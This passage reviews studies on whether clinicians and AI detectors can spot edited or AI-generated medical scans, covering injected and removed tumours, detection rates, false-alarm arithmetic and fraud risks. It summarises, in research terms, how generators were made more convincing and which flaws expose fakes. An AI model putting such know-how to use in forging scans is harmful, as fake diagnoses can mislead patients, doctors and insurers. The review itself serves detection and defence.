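Readers 1 and 2 also did the sessions with smaller versions of the mammograms (1024 by 832 pixels). Before training, Reader 1 recognised 61% of the small fakes and 29% of the larger ones. Reader 2 recognised 31% of the small fakes and 51% of the larger ones, but raised far fewer false alarms on the small images. Both had higher overall accuracy on the small images, though Reader 2's was only three percentage points higher. Zhou and colleagues conclude that high-resolution fakes are harder to recognise.

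In an earlier experiment, by contrast, three radiologists spotted edits to mammograms much more easily at the higher of two resolutions (Becker, Jendele and colleagues, 2018, *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*). The two results are compatible, because higher resolution gives an editing program more room for both realistic detail and mistakes.

CycleGAN trains two generators together. Here, one made healthy mammograms look cancerous and the other did the reverse. Training reduces the difference between an original image and the version that has passed through both generators, which preserves most of the patient's anatomy. This method does not need images of the same breast with and without cancer, which would be hard to collect.

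The team used only 680 mammograms from 334 patients. Jarrel Seah, a Melbourne researcher who was not involved in the study, told Inside Science that he found this small number more interesting than the images' ability to fool people.

The software first learned to change brightness and contrast, then the amount of dense breast tissue, then the thickness of the skin. It learned to add and remove lumps only later. It tended to place new lumps on top of existing islands of tissue or harmless findings, and its additions generally looked more realistic than its removals. With long training, it also left a faint grid or checkerboard pattern, a known flaw of GANs caused by how they enlarge images. For the first reading test, the team used a version from earlier in training, when the pattern was less obvious.

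That test used 60 mammograms, half of them edited, at 256 by 256 pixels. The readers knew a computer had modified some of the images. For each image, they rated the likelihood of cancer on a five-point scale and then said whether it was original or modified. Becker and colleagues scored the cancer ratings against the patient's true condition. Forty of the images formed 20 pairs, each with an original and its edited version, so the readers saw some breasts twice. This might have given them clues they would not get in ordinary work.

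The edits markedly affected only one reader's cancer ratings. That reader's AUC fell from 0.85 on original images to 0.63 on edited ones, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The other two readers scored about the same on both kinds, which suggests that at this size the edits often failed to change what they saw. The reader whose ratings suffered was also the only one who could tell edited images from originals, labelling about 66% correctly. The other two labelled 48% and 50% correctly, no better than chance.

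For the second test, the team more than tripled the number of pixels, to 512 by 408, and used 72 images. The readers now knew how the first test had turned out, that CycleGAN had made the edits, and roughly what flaws to look for. They recognised the edited images reliably, with AUCs of 0.92, 0.92 and 0.97. Becker and colleagues attribute this to the more visible flaws, but the readers' new knowledge may also have helped, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

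Even so, the edits distorted the readers' cancer ratings more than before. The 2018 version of the paper gives the three readers AUCs of 0.78, 0.77 and 0.84 on original images and 0.69, 0.59 and 0.60 on edited ones. The later journal version gives averages of 0.80 and 0.37, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Can an AI algorithm fool radiologists?* The 2018 figures for edited images were probably inverted, since subtracting each from 1 gives 0.31, 0.41 and 0.40, which average 0.37, matching the journal version.

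An AUC below 0.5 on the edited images means that the readers tended to rate people without cancer as more suspicious than people with it. They knew that nearly all of these images were fake and still could not tell who was ill. However, the five-point scale gave them no way to reject an image, so they may simply have rated what the image showed.

AuntMinnieEurope's statement that the technology "isn't yet capable of fooling radiologists" fairly summarizes how well radiologists detected the larger fakes, but it does not fit their cancer ratings on the same images.

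### Chest X-rays with a false enlarged heart

In *Jekyll*, Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues (2021) tested diagnosis and detection in separate tasks. Their software turned X-rays of people without disease into X-rays showing cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart usually caused by heart disease. It works on the same principle as CycleGAN, but during training one AI also checks whether the new image shows the disease, and another checks whether it still resembles the same patient.

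The second check makes it harder to expose a fake by comparing it with the patient's earlier scans. In a test on 6,235 X-rays, a separate diagnostic AI read every original as free of disease but reported an enlarged heart in 82.8% of the edited versions. An AI trained to recognise individual patients from their X-rays still matched 95.2% of the edited versions to the right person. The team could also produce intermediate stages, so that a heart appeared to grow from one visit to the next. A doctor who took part in the study found several of these examples plausible.

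The three human readers worked at different hospitals and had experience with chest X-rays, but they were resident physicians in internal or general medicine, not radiologists. The researchers made the fakes more convincing by using only those to which the diagnostic AI gave a probability of disease above 80%, and by sharpening the blurred lettering in the corner. An attacker could take similar steps, so they do not make the test unrealistic, but the results are for selected fakes at a low resolution of 256 by 256 pixels.

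In the first task, the doctors did not know that any images were fake. Each examined 150 X-rays and decided whether the heart was enlarged. Fifty were genuine and showed no disease, 50 were genuine and showed an enlarged heart, and 50 were fake.

All three doctors saw an enlarged heart in 60% of the fakes, and at least two of the three did so in 80%. Counted by individual reading, they diagnosed the disease in about 119 of 150 readings of the fakes, a misdiagnosis rate of 79%. They diagnosed it in about 123 of 150 readings of genuinely enlarged hearts (82%) and in only about 12 of 150 readings of X-rays without disease (8%). The edit therefore made a healthy person nearly as likely to receive the diagnosis as someone who really had the condition. (These counts are reconstructions from the published percentages, and the researchers discarded five uncertain answers out of 450, which could shift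 them slightly.)

Mangaokar and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the doctors' majority verdicts on the fake images and on images of genuine disease. But with only 50 images of each kind, the test could have missed a fairly large difference. The comparison with healthy X-rays is stronger evidence that the edits worked, because the gap between 79% and 8% is so large.

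In the second task, the doctors knew that some images were computer-generated and had to label 100 X-rays as real or fake. Half were real X-rays showing an enlarged heart, and half were fakes. The three doctors labelled 48%, 48% and 55% correctly, about the same as guessing. They also disagreed about which images were fake, so they do not seem to have noticed a shared flaw.

The published error rates suggest that the doctors seldom called anything fake. The paper does not define "positive" in its tables, but if it means "fake", the doctors recognised the fakes in 25 of 150 readings (17%) and mistook genuine X-rays for fakes in 24 of 150 (16%). A doctor's judgement that an X-ray was fake was therefore almost no help in telling whether it was genuine.

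### Which results can be compared

| Study and task | Readers | Images | Blind or informed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues: label real, fake or unsure, before training | 5 breast radiologists | 436 mammograms, 221 edited | Close to informed: "not real" was a possible answer | Detection rate 29% to 71%; overall accuracy 53% to 82% |
| Zhou and colleagues: the same task after training | The same 5 | 440 mammograms, 217 edited | Informed | Detection rate 27% to 70%; overall accuracy 46% to 82% |
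| Becker and colleagues: rate cancer and label edits, low resolution | 3 radiologists | 60 mammograms, 30 edited | Informed | About 48% to 66% labelled correctly; cancer ratings markedly worse for one reader |
| Becker and colleagues: the same tasks at higher resolution | 3 radiologists | 72 mammograms, originals and edits | Informed, and told what flaws to expect | AUC for spotting edits 0.92 to 0.97; average AUC for cancer 0.80 on originals, 0.37 on edits |
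| Mangaokar and colleagues: diagnose an enlarged heart | 3 resident physicians | 150 chest X-rays, 50 edited | Blind | Misdiagnosis rate about 79% |
| Mangaokar and colleagues: label real or fake | The same 3 | 100 chest X-rays, 50 edited | Informed | Detection rate about 17%; overall accuracy 48% to 55% |

Overall accuracy is the fairest way to compare readers across these labelling tests, since about half the images in each were edited. By that measure, the readers in Zhou and colleagues' main test did somewhat better than those in the chest X-ray study and the first CycleGAN test. Zhou's readers were breast specialists looking at much larger images, and they saw enough fakes to become familiar with them. The readers in the second CycleGAN test did best, on images with flaws they had learned to expect. The quality of the fakes probably matters at least as much as the skill of the readers,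 so none of these figures is a fixed human detection rate.

The 79% misdiagnosis rate for false enlarged hearts is best compared with CT-GAN's 99% for injected lung cancers, because in both cases unsuspecting doctors diagnosed a disease in people who did not have it. The X-ray fakes were not necessarily less convincing, since whether a heart is enlarged is a matter of degree and the same doctors missed nearly a fifth of the genuine cases.

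The mammogram and chest X-ray studies give no figure comparable to CT-GAN's 90% for removals. Mangaokar and colleagues tested their readers only on injections. Becker and colleagues warned their readers about edits and combined injections and removals in one AUC.

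## Can clinicians recognise scans generated entirely by AI?

Seventeen radiologists who knew that some of the X-rays they were viewing were synthetic labelled about three-quarters of them correctly, compared with the half expected from guessing. Before they knew, ten of the 17 had reviewed a set that was half synthetic without reporting that it contained AI-generated images. *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging* (Tordjman, Yuce and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which RSNA announced in a press release. Two later studies, one with far more readers and one with newer image generators, found broadly similar results, but fakes based on a real person's X-ray were harder to spot.

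### Seventeen radiologists and 264 X-rays

The radiologists worked at 12 centres in six countries (the United States, France, Germany, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates) and had 0 to 40 years of experience. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, the study ran from April to August 2025 and used two sets of X-rays. The first had 77 genuine images and 77 made with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and covered several body parts, including chests, spines and hands. The second had 55 genuine chest X-rays and 55 from RoentGen, the Stanford generator.

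*AI-generated x-rays now fool radiologists* reports that the researchers first checked the fakes for large flaws and obvious anatomical errors. The results therefore apply to selected fakes, not to everything the generators produce, though a forger would presumably make the same checks.

In the blind phase, the radiologists rated the technical quality of the X-rays in the GPT-4o set and gave diagnoses. The researchers then asked the radiologists whether they had noticed anything unusual. Seven of the 17 (41%) said that some of the images were AI-generated.

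The 41% is the share of radiologists who became suspicious, not the share of fakes they detected, and press reports often blur the difference. Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, wrote that only seven of the 17 "were able to spot the AI-created radiographs", which sounds as if those seven had picked out the fakes. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* misreported the figure as the share who thought the AI images had poor technical quality. A radiologist who suspected one X-ray counts the same as one who suspected all 77, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from the figure. It is also imprecise, because with only 17 readers the true share among similar radiologists could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 64%.

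JUCM reports that the radiologists diagnosed both the genuine and the synthetic X-rays with about 92% accuracy. A correct diagnosis of a synthetic X-ray is the one the image was made to show, so someone who used such an image to claim a broken hand would usually have got the diagnosis they wanted.

An experiment on training AI also suggests that synthetic X-rays contain realistic signs of disease. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained an AI to recognise pneumonia using only chest X-rays generated by Nano Banana, a general-purpose image generator. It scored an AUC of 0.88 on real X-rays. An AI trained on the same number of real images scored 0.91, and the difference was not statistically significant.

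### What changed after the warning

In the informed phase, the radiologists labelled each X-ray as real or synthetic. Their average accuracy was 75% on the GPT-4o set (95% confidence interval 68% to 81%) and 70% on the RoentGen set (62% to 78%). The difference could be due to chance (P = .07).

Individual radiologists scored between 58% and 92% on the GPT-4o set. RSNA wrote that accuracy on the RoentGen set "ranged from 62% to 78%", but those numbers match the confidence interval in the abstract, so they describe the uncertainty in the average, not the lowest and highest individual scores.

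Accuracy does not measure how many fakes the radiologists missed. Hall quotes Tordjman as saying that the experts missed one in five AI-generated X-rays. Half the set was genuine, so this fits an accuracy of 75% only if the radiologists also called about 30% of the genuine X-rays fake. The 75% figure is safer to quote than the one in five.

Years of experience made no difference, but musculoskeletal radiologists, who specialise in bones and joints, did significantly better than the others, probably because the set included many bones and several of the signs that an image was fake were in them.

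### The visual signs of a synthetic X-ray

Tordjman told RSNA that synthetic X-rays "often look too perfect". The bones are too smooth, the spines too straight, the lungs too symmetrical and the blood vessel patterns too regular. Fractures look unusually clean and often appear on only one side of the bone.

Radiologists most often cited smooth bone with an outer layer of even thickness as a sign of a fake, noting it in 47% of cases, according to Hall. They noted uniform grain in 35% and slightly unnatural soft tissue in 30%. Each sign appeared in fewer than half the cases, so a radiologist who relied on only one would miss most of the fakes. Other signs, such as straight spines and symmetrical lungs, can also appear in healthy people. Radiology Business reports that the researchers doubted whether knowing these features would be enough to recognise fakes.

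A set of the images has been published with interactive quizzes so that radiologists can practise. Whether practice helps is uncertain, because side-by-side training clearly improved only one of the five readers in the mammogram study by Zhou and colleagues.

Visual signs also go out of date. Hall notes the researchers' warning that updates to GPT-4o might remove the patterns they found. Peng and colleagues found different flaws in images straight from Nano Banana, such as digital watermarks and an unusually wide field of view. They cropped the images before using them for most of their tests. After clinicians pointed out flaws in some low-quality CT images and the generator revised them, the average clinician rating rose from 3.1 to 4.3 on a scale from 1 (not plausible) to 5 (indistinguishable from a real scan).

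### Can chatbots recognise the fakes?

Tordjman and colleagues also gave the X-rays to four multimodal language models (chatbots that accept images as well as text) and asked whether each X-ray was AI-generated or authentic. On the GPT-4o set, GPT-4o labelled 85.1% correctly and GPT-5 82.5%. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick labelled 59.1% correctly and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.5%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing with 154 images.

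The two best models came from OpenAI, whose software had also made the fakes. GPT-4o may have been better at recognising X-rays it had generated than synthetic X-rays in general, since its accuracy fell to 75.5% on the RoentGen set, where the four models ranged from 52% to 89%. A hospital would not know which generator a forger had used, so it could not choose a chatbot to match. The best radiologist (92%) was also more accurate than the best chatbot on the GPT-4o set. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores may not apply to current ones.

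Detection software can do much better, but only when the genuine scans come from a familiar source. In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on genuine chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and synthetic ones from a single generator. It correctly flagged 4,677 of 5,000 fakes (94%) from a different generator, and wrongly flagged only 110 of 2,297 other genuine NIH X-rays (5%). But it also flagged 568 of 957 genuine X-rays (59%) from an Indiana University collection, because its threshold for calling an image synthetic suited only the NIH collection.

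### CT, MRI and ultrasound

Tordjman and colleagues tested only X-rays. Cronshaw and Williams, of the University of Edinburgh, covered more types of scan in *Real or not real?* (2026), published in *Clinical Radiology*. In their online survey, 182 radiologists labelled 20 synthetic and ten genuine images as real or AI-generated, and rated their confidence in each answer from one to five.

Cronshaw and Williams made the fakes with Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator. According to EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills*, they adapted it to each type of scan using only 20 to 30 reference images, nearly all showing normal anatomy. The radiologists therefore mostly judged images of healthy bodies, and they did not have to make a diagnosis.

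The radiologists recognised 75.0% of the synthetic images and 83.4% of the genuine ones, so they mistook 16.6% of genuine images for synthetic. Their average confidence was almost the same for synthetic images (3.50) and genuine ones (3.56). Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI affected the results. Radiologists who specialised in the relevant area did slightly better than the others, at 80.7% compared with 76.9%.

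Accuracy was 91% for X-rays and 88% for ultrasound, but only 77% for MRI and 70% for CT. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports these differences as not statistically significant, but gives a p-value of 0.015, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The more serious problem is that the 30 images included only a handful of each type of scan, so one or two very good fakes could account for much of the gap. The three most convincing fakes were all head CTs, which 24%, 43% and 59% of the radiologists recognised as synthetic.

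The CT and MRI results also apply only to single flat images. A real CT is a stack of slices, and a radiologist scrolls through it to follow each vessel and airway from one slice to the next. To fake a whole examination, a generator would have to keep the anatomy consistent across every slice. Tordjman described 3D synthetic CT and MRI as the next logical step.

Another small test suggests that readers can also be too suspicious. In *Generative AI for spatial tumor growth on MRI* (2026), five experts judged an equal mix of real and generated brain tumour MRIs and were right 53% of the time. They called 65.7% of all the images generated, which implies that they caught about 69% of the fakes but also rejected about 63% of the real images. The two neuroradiologists in the pituitary tumour test made the opposite mistake, accepting nearly everything and catching 19% of the fakes. Despite this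 difference in detection rates, both groups' overall accuracy was close to chance.

### Are newer generators harder to catch?

Another reader test from 2026, *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, used two newer general-purpose generators, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview. Researchers in China took 320 genuine chest X-rays showing an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lung or pneumonia. They gave each generator the findings from the radiology report and the patient's age and sex, and asked for a matching X-ray. Each generator made two X-rays per case, one from the text alone and one from the text and a normal X-ray of a different person of the same sex and similar age.

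Four radiologists then judged all 1,600 images one at a time. They knew what finding each image was supposed to show, but not how many were fake. They recognised 45.0% of the synthetic X-rays and called 7.6% of the genuine ones fake.

The 45% is a detection rate, while the 75% in the study by Tordjman and colleagues is accuracy over real and fake images together, so the two are not directly comparable. Balanced accuracy allows a fairer comparison. It is the average of the share of fakes labelled correctly and the share of genuine images labelled correctly, so guessing scores 50% whatever the proportion of fakes.

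| Test | Readers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GAN-made knee X-rays | 15 | 61% |
| Tordjman and colleagues, GPT-4o X-rays | 17 | 75% |
| Tordjman and colleagues, RoentGen chest X-rays | 17 | 70% |
| Cronshaw and Williams, several types of scan | 182 | 79% |
| gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview, from text alone | 4 | 74% |
| The same generators, working from a real X-ray | 4 | 63% |
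| Generated brain tumour MRIs | 5 | 53% |

By this measure, the newer generators working from text were about as easy to catch as GPT-4o. Fakes were also not easy to spot before these tools existed. The knee X-rays in the table come from *DeepFake knee osteoarthritis X-rays from generative adversarial neural networks deceive medical experts* (2022), in which ten radiologists and five orthopaedic surgeons judged 60 images. These tests differ too much in their readers and images to show whether fakes in general are improving.

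The comparison within the Chinese study is more reliable because the same four radiologists judged both kinds of fake. They recognised 56.1% of those made from text alone and 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray. A generator given a real X-ray can keep much of the anatomy and grain and mainly has to add the disease, whereas one working from text has to invent the whole chest. A collapsed lung was the easiest finding to recognise as fake, perhaps because its appearance depends on a very fine line at the lung's edge.

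The radiologists differed widely in how many of the fakes based on real X-rays they caught. Going by the paper's counts, the radiologist with 13 years of experience caught 51%, the one with 20 years caught 43%, the one with 16 years caught 30%, and the one with four years caught 12%. The lowest rate may reflect inexperience or a reluctance to call anything fake.

Each radiologist then compared the fakes they had missed, among those based on real X-rays, side by side with the genuine X-ray of the disease that each fake was meant to imitate. They correctly identified the AI-generated image 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So most of these fakes contained visible flaws that the radiologists had overlooked without a genuine image for comparison. Synthetic images made up 80% of the images in this study. In a hospital, where they would be rare, a much larger share of the images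 that radiologists called fake would be genuine.

### Why synthetic scans suit fraud

Someone who wants to change a particular patient's treatment would usually do better with an edited scan than a wholly synthetic one, because a synthetic scan will not match the patient's earlier scans. Clinicians can notice the mismatch only if earlier scans exist and somebody has time to look at them.

In fraud, the person who supplies the image often controls what it can be compared with. An insurer may receive one X-ray of a broken wrist and have no other picture of that wrist. According to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), synthetic scans are likely to reach clinicians and insurers through patient uploads, outside referrals and messages. None of these routes requires breaking into a hospital network. Tordjman and colleagues mention possible misuse in insurance claims, lawsuits and Munchausen syndrome,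 in which people fake or cause their own illness to get medical care. Cronshaw and Williams add scientific publishing, and ask journal editors and reviewers to watch for fake images.

Shahriyar and colleagues point out that a synthetic X-ray is harmless if its maker declares it as material for training AI, but becomes false evidence if someone submits it as a record of a real examination. Even a perfect reading of the image cannot establish that the examination took place. According to AuntMinnie's *Can you spot a ‘deepfake’ x-ray?*, Bhayana and Krishna of the University of Toronto argued in an editorial that visual inspection alone may no longer be enough to verify an image. Their editorial was published with the study by Tordjman and colleagues, who recommend watermarks and digital signatures for this reason.

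Earlier scans offer less protection against generators that can work from a real X-ray. A fake based on a person's own normal X-ray keeps much of their anatomy, so it might pass a comparison with older images. The Chinese researchers warn that people could use such fakes to commit insurance fraud or obtain a disability certificate, but they did not test this. The radiologists in their study knew they were looking for fakes, whereas a claims assessor may not have been warned or trained to read X-rays.

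## Do these laboratory rates carry over to a working hospital?

Clinicians in a working hospital would probably catch a smaller share of manipulated scans than the readers in these experiments did. Many of those readers knew they were looking for fakes, and in most of the tests about half the scans were fake. In a hospital, fakes are presumably rare and nobody is looking for them. The misdiagnosis rates are harder to carry over, because a doctor can check an injected tumour against other evidence before treating it, but a removed tumour may never prompt another test.

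### Why nearly every warning would be a false alarm

Whether a clinician's suspicion is worth acting on depends on how common fakes are. To illustrate, we can use figures from Cronshaw and Williams' survey of 182 radiologists, which AuntMinnie reports found a detection rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 16.6%.

Suppose a radiologist with those rates reads 10,000 scans, half of them fake. She flags as fake 3,750 of the 5,000 fakes and 830 of the 5,000 genuine scans, so 82% of her 4,580 flags are correct.

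Now suppose only one of the 10,000 scans is fake, an assumed figure because nobody knows the real one. She has a 75% chance of flagging the fake and also flags about 1,660 of the 9,999 genuine scans. On average, about one in 2,200 of her flags is correct.

Her skill is the same in both cases. If p is the share of scans that are fake, then:

share of flags that are right = (0.75 × p) / (0.75 × p + 0.166 × (1 − p))

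| Share of scans that are fake | Flags per 10,000 scans | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds (the mix in the survey) | about 5,550 | 90% |
| Half | 4,580 | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | about 1,720 | 1 in 23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,670 | 1 in 220 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1,660 | 1 in 2,200 |

A flag multiplies the odds that a scan is fake by 4.5, which is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. But if the odds start at 1 in 10,000, a flagged scan is still almost certainly genuine.

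A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day would take 200 working days, or about a year, to read 10,000. In that time she would meet one fake, which she might miss, and raise about eight false alarms a day. For half her flags to be correct, she would have to catch 75% of the fakes while flagging no more than one genuine scan in about 13,000. No reader in any of these experiments came close to that performance.

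Such a reader would soon stop flagging scans. Each flag takes somebody's time and delays a patient's report, and after a month she would have raised about 160, almost certainly all wrong. Mirsky and colleagues expected this from their results, and wrote that radiologists who are likely to be mistaken may choose not to report what they notice.

She could instead keep flagging but demand stronger evidence. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such decisions, treats a reader's ability to distinguish two kinds of image separately from her criterion, which is how much evidence she needs before she calls an image fake. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) gives the usual formula for ability, known as d′. Applied to fakes, it is z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a rate into a position on a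 bell curve. For the radiologist in the example, d′ is 0.67 − (−0.97), or 1.64. If her ability stays the same and she becomes stricter, both rates fall.

| Criterion | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Flags in 10,000 scans with one fake | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the survey | 16.6% | 75% | about 1,660 | 1 in 2,200 |
| Stricter | 1% | 25% | about 100 | 1 in 400 |
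| Very strict | 0.1% | 7% | about 10 | 1 in 140 |

The last two rows are calculated as if the 182 radiologists were one average reader, so they are only a rough guide. They suggest that such a reader could reduce false alarms to a manageable number only by missing more than 90% of the fakes.

### Radiologists miss more of what they rarely see

People also tend to become stricter without deciding to, because what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this with real cancers. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine breast screening. The 14 radiologists had agreed to join a study, but none reported recognising an inserted case. The insertions raised the share of mammograms showing cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%.

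In the clinic, the radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

The two settings differed in more than rarity. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew that they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on the result. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful there, so they think rarity is the likelier reason that the same images led to more than twice as many misses in the hospital as in the laboratory.

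In laboratory experiments that change only how often the target appears, people also miss a larger share of targets when they are rarer. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes one in which participants missed 7% of targets when these appeared in 50% of images, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. It also cites earlier studies in which readers detected a smaller share of blood clots in the lungs and of wrist fractures when these were less common.

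*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to say one was present, but their ability to distinguish targets from other things did not reliably change. The average shift may be an overestimate, because small studies tended to report larger effects and the researchers could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. Few of the studies tested a prevalence below 1%, and 1% is still a hundred times the rate of fakes in the example.

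Not every experiment finds that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no such increase, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy. The cause of the effect is also unsettled. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 members of the public and attributed the misses to drifting attention. If they are right, a radiologist who concentrates on every scan may be less affected by rarity than the averages suggest.

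Feedback also affects people's judgments, which makes it harder to predict how radiologists would handle fakes. Lyu and colleagues asked experts and novices to pick out abnormal blood cells, and reduced the share of abnormal cells from 50% to 20%. Both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal when they learned after each answer whether it was right, though the experts changed less. Without that feedback, and without being told how common abnormal cells were, they changed little or not at all.

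The rarity of fakes may lead radiologists to miss more of them, even though radiologists almost never learn whether a scan they accepted was fake. Lyu and colleagues also point to studies, including the one by Evans and colleagues, in which people missed more targets when targets were rare, even without feedback, because they already knew about the rarity. Radiologists presumably believe that fakes are almost unheard of. Those who did flag scans would also get some feedback, because repeated checks would find nothing wrong.

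A recent warning may considerably change how a radiologist behaves. Lyu and colleagues describe experiments in which people who got no feedback began counting more things as targets when targets became scarce. In the mammogram study by Zhou and colleagues, two radiologists called 40% of the images fake in a session that contained no fakes. A hospital that warned its staff might therefore get many false alarms at first and no reports later.

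The rarity of disease could also change the misdiagnosis rates. In Mirsky and colleagues' blind trial, 40 of the 80 CTs appeared to show cancer (30 with injected cancers and ten with real ones). In a screening programme, far fewer would. If radiologists overlook more real tumours when cancer is rare, they should also overlook more injected ones, and so correctly diagnose the healthy patient by accident. They should also be more likely to accept a scan as clear when someone has removed a tumour from it. Both effects may be modest, because the injected nodules averaged 14.4 mm across, which makes them hard to overlook, and the radiologists already missed 90% of the removals, which leaves little room for an increase.

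Evans and colleagues' method could resolve much of this uncertainty. They gave the inserted cases fictitious names and kept them out of the official records, so no patient was at risk. None of the experiments on manipulated scans described so far tested radiologists this way during their ordinary work.

### How much three readers and 30 scans can prove

The blind trial produced 90 readings of scans with injected cancer, but these were not independent because they came from only three radiologists reading the same 30 scans. If the software made a very convincing nodule, all three radiologists saw it, so one good forgery counted as three successes. Each radiologist's habits also affected 30 readings.

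Two of the three radiologists diagnosed cancer in all 30 patients. If this kind of injection actually failed 10% of the time, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The usual standard rejects explanations that would produce the result less than 5% of the time, so 30 successes rule out failure rates above about 10% but not below. Even if all three radiologists had diagnosed cancer in every patient, counting their readings as 90 independent successes would put that limit far too low, at about 3%, because they all read scans of the same 30 patients.

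The removal figures are less certain. The radiologist who did best missed the cancer in 26 of the 30 patients whose tumours the software had erased, a misdiagnosis rate of 87%. With 30 scans, the 95% confidence interval is about 69% to 96%.

The three radiologists caught two, three and four of the 30 removals, but the published counts do not show whether they caught the same ones. Together they caught between four different removals, if their catches overlapped completely, and nine, if there was no overlap, so at least 21 of the 30 misled all three.

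Mirsky and colleagues argue that adding more radiologists would probably not have changed the results, because their readers and the AI agreed so closely. Fleiss' kappa was 0.84, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This supports the idea that the edits were convincing to people like these three radiologists, but it is weaker evidence about radiologists with much more experience or a different specialty. Adding readers would also not show how well other editing software performs, because one program made all the edits.

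Small samples are an even bigger problem for false alarm rates. Before training, one of Zhou and colleagues' readers recognised 100% of about 215 genuine mammograms as genuine, rounded to the nearest percentage point. Even if she made no mistakes, her true false alarm rate could be as high as 1.4%, or 140 in 10,000 genuine scans. To confirm that a reader flags fewer than one genuine scan in 13,000, she would have to review about 40,000 of them without a false alarm.

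### What the rest of the patient's care might reveal

A hospital diagnosis usually rests on more than one scan. Mirsky and colleagues gave their radiologists complete CTs, but mention no earlier scans, medical notes or test results. Their error rates of 99% and 90% are therefore best understood as applying to reading the scan, not to the whole process that leads to treatment. How much the rest of that process would help catch an edit depends on the type of edit. The reader studies did not test this, so most of what follows is inference.

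Earlier scans should be most useful for detecting tampering when an attacker removes a tumour that doctors already know about. A 14 mm nodule does not normally vanish without treatment, so a radiologist comparing the new CT with last year's would want to know why it had. Earlier scans are less useful against an injected nodule, because finding new growths is one of the main reasons for comparing scans. They can't help when the scan is a patient's first, and an attacker with access to the archive might be able to change the old scans as well as the new one.

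A doctor could detect either kind of edit by comparing the scan with the patient's history. If a man has lost weight and is coughing blood, his doctor may not accept a clear CT. People in screening programmes usually have no symptoms to compare with the image, and Mirsky and colleagues name them among the likely victims. These programmes exist to find tumours in people who seem healthy, so a fake tumour in a smoker's annual scan may not arouse suspicion.

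Second readers protect against oversight, but they see the same manipulated image as the first reader. When one radiologist in the blind trial overlooked an injected nodule, the other two reported cancer in that patient, so a second opinion would have replaced the only correct diagnosis with a wrong one. A second reader might help a little with removals, though the three radiologists together caught at most nine of the 30.

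A second reader may counter the effects of rarity better than inserted test images do. According to its title, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images "does not improve sensitivity over double screening", in which two people check each image. The comparison covered cancers visible in the image, not ones someone had erased.

A biopsy is the strongest check on an injected tumour, because it examines the patient's tissue and not the image. If the doctor takes a new CT to guide the needle, it may not show the tumour. A negative biopsy might not settle the question immediately, since the doctor could suspect that the needle had missed. About two-thirds of patients would have waited for follow-up scans instead of having an immediate biopsy, based on the radiologists' advice in the blind trial.

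Even a successful check may come too late to prevent harm. Mirsky and colleagues point out that many attackers would only need to frighten someone. A political candidate, for example, could withdraw from a race before a second scan cleared him.

Time pressure could raise or lower these rates. The radiologists in Mirsky and colleagues' trials spent about ten minutes on each scan, so haste does not explain their errors. A hurried radiologist would be less likely to notice odd grain around a fake nodule, but also more likely to overlook the nodule. None of the reader studies described so far varied the time available.

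Nearly all of these weaknesses make removals harder to catch. Most of these checks never take place after a clear scan, so the error may last until the patient develops symptoms. The share of patients who end up with a lasting wrong diagnosis is probably well below 99% for injections. For removals in people without symptoms, there is little reason to expect a share much lower than in the laboratory.

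### Has anyone tampered with a real patient's scan?

Criminals have used false medical evidence, but the documented cases mostly involve paperwork. Someone who only wants to be paid can forge a report without altering the image. AuntMinnie's *President of Ohio portable x-ray firm gets 15-year prison term* describes a man who billed for X-ray services to nursing home patients on days when they were in hospital. During an audit, he created false order forms and radiology reports to cover up the scheme.

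The OECD's *Man Uses AI to Forge Medical Documents for Restaurant Extortion in Shanghai* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, describes a closer case. A man used AI to forge medical documents and images, claimed that restaurants had given him food poisoning, and got 2,500 yuan from two of them before police arrested him. But doctors do not usually diagnose food poisoning from a scan, so this is weak evidence that anyone has used a synthetic scan for fraud.

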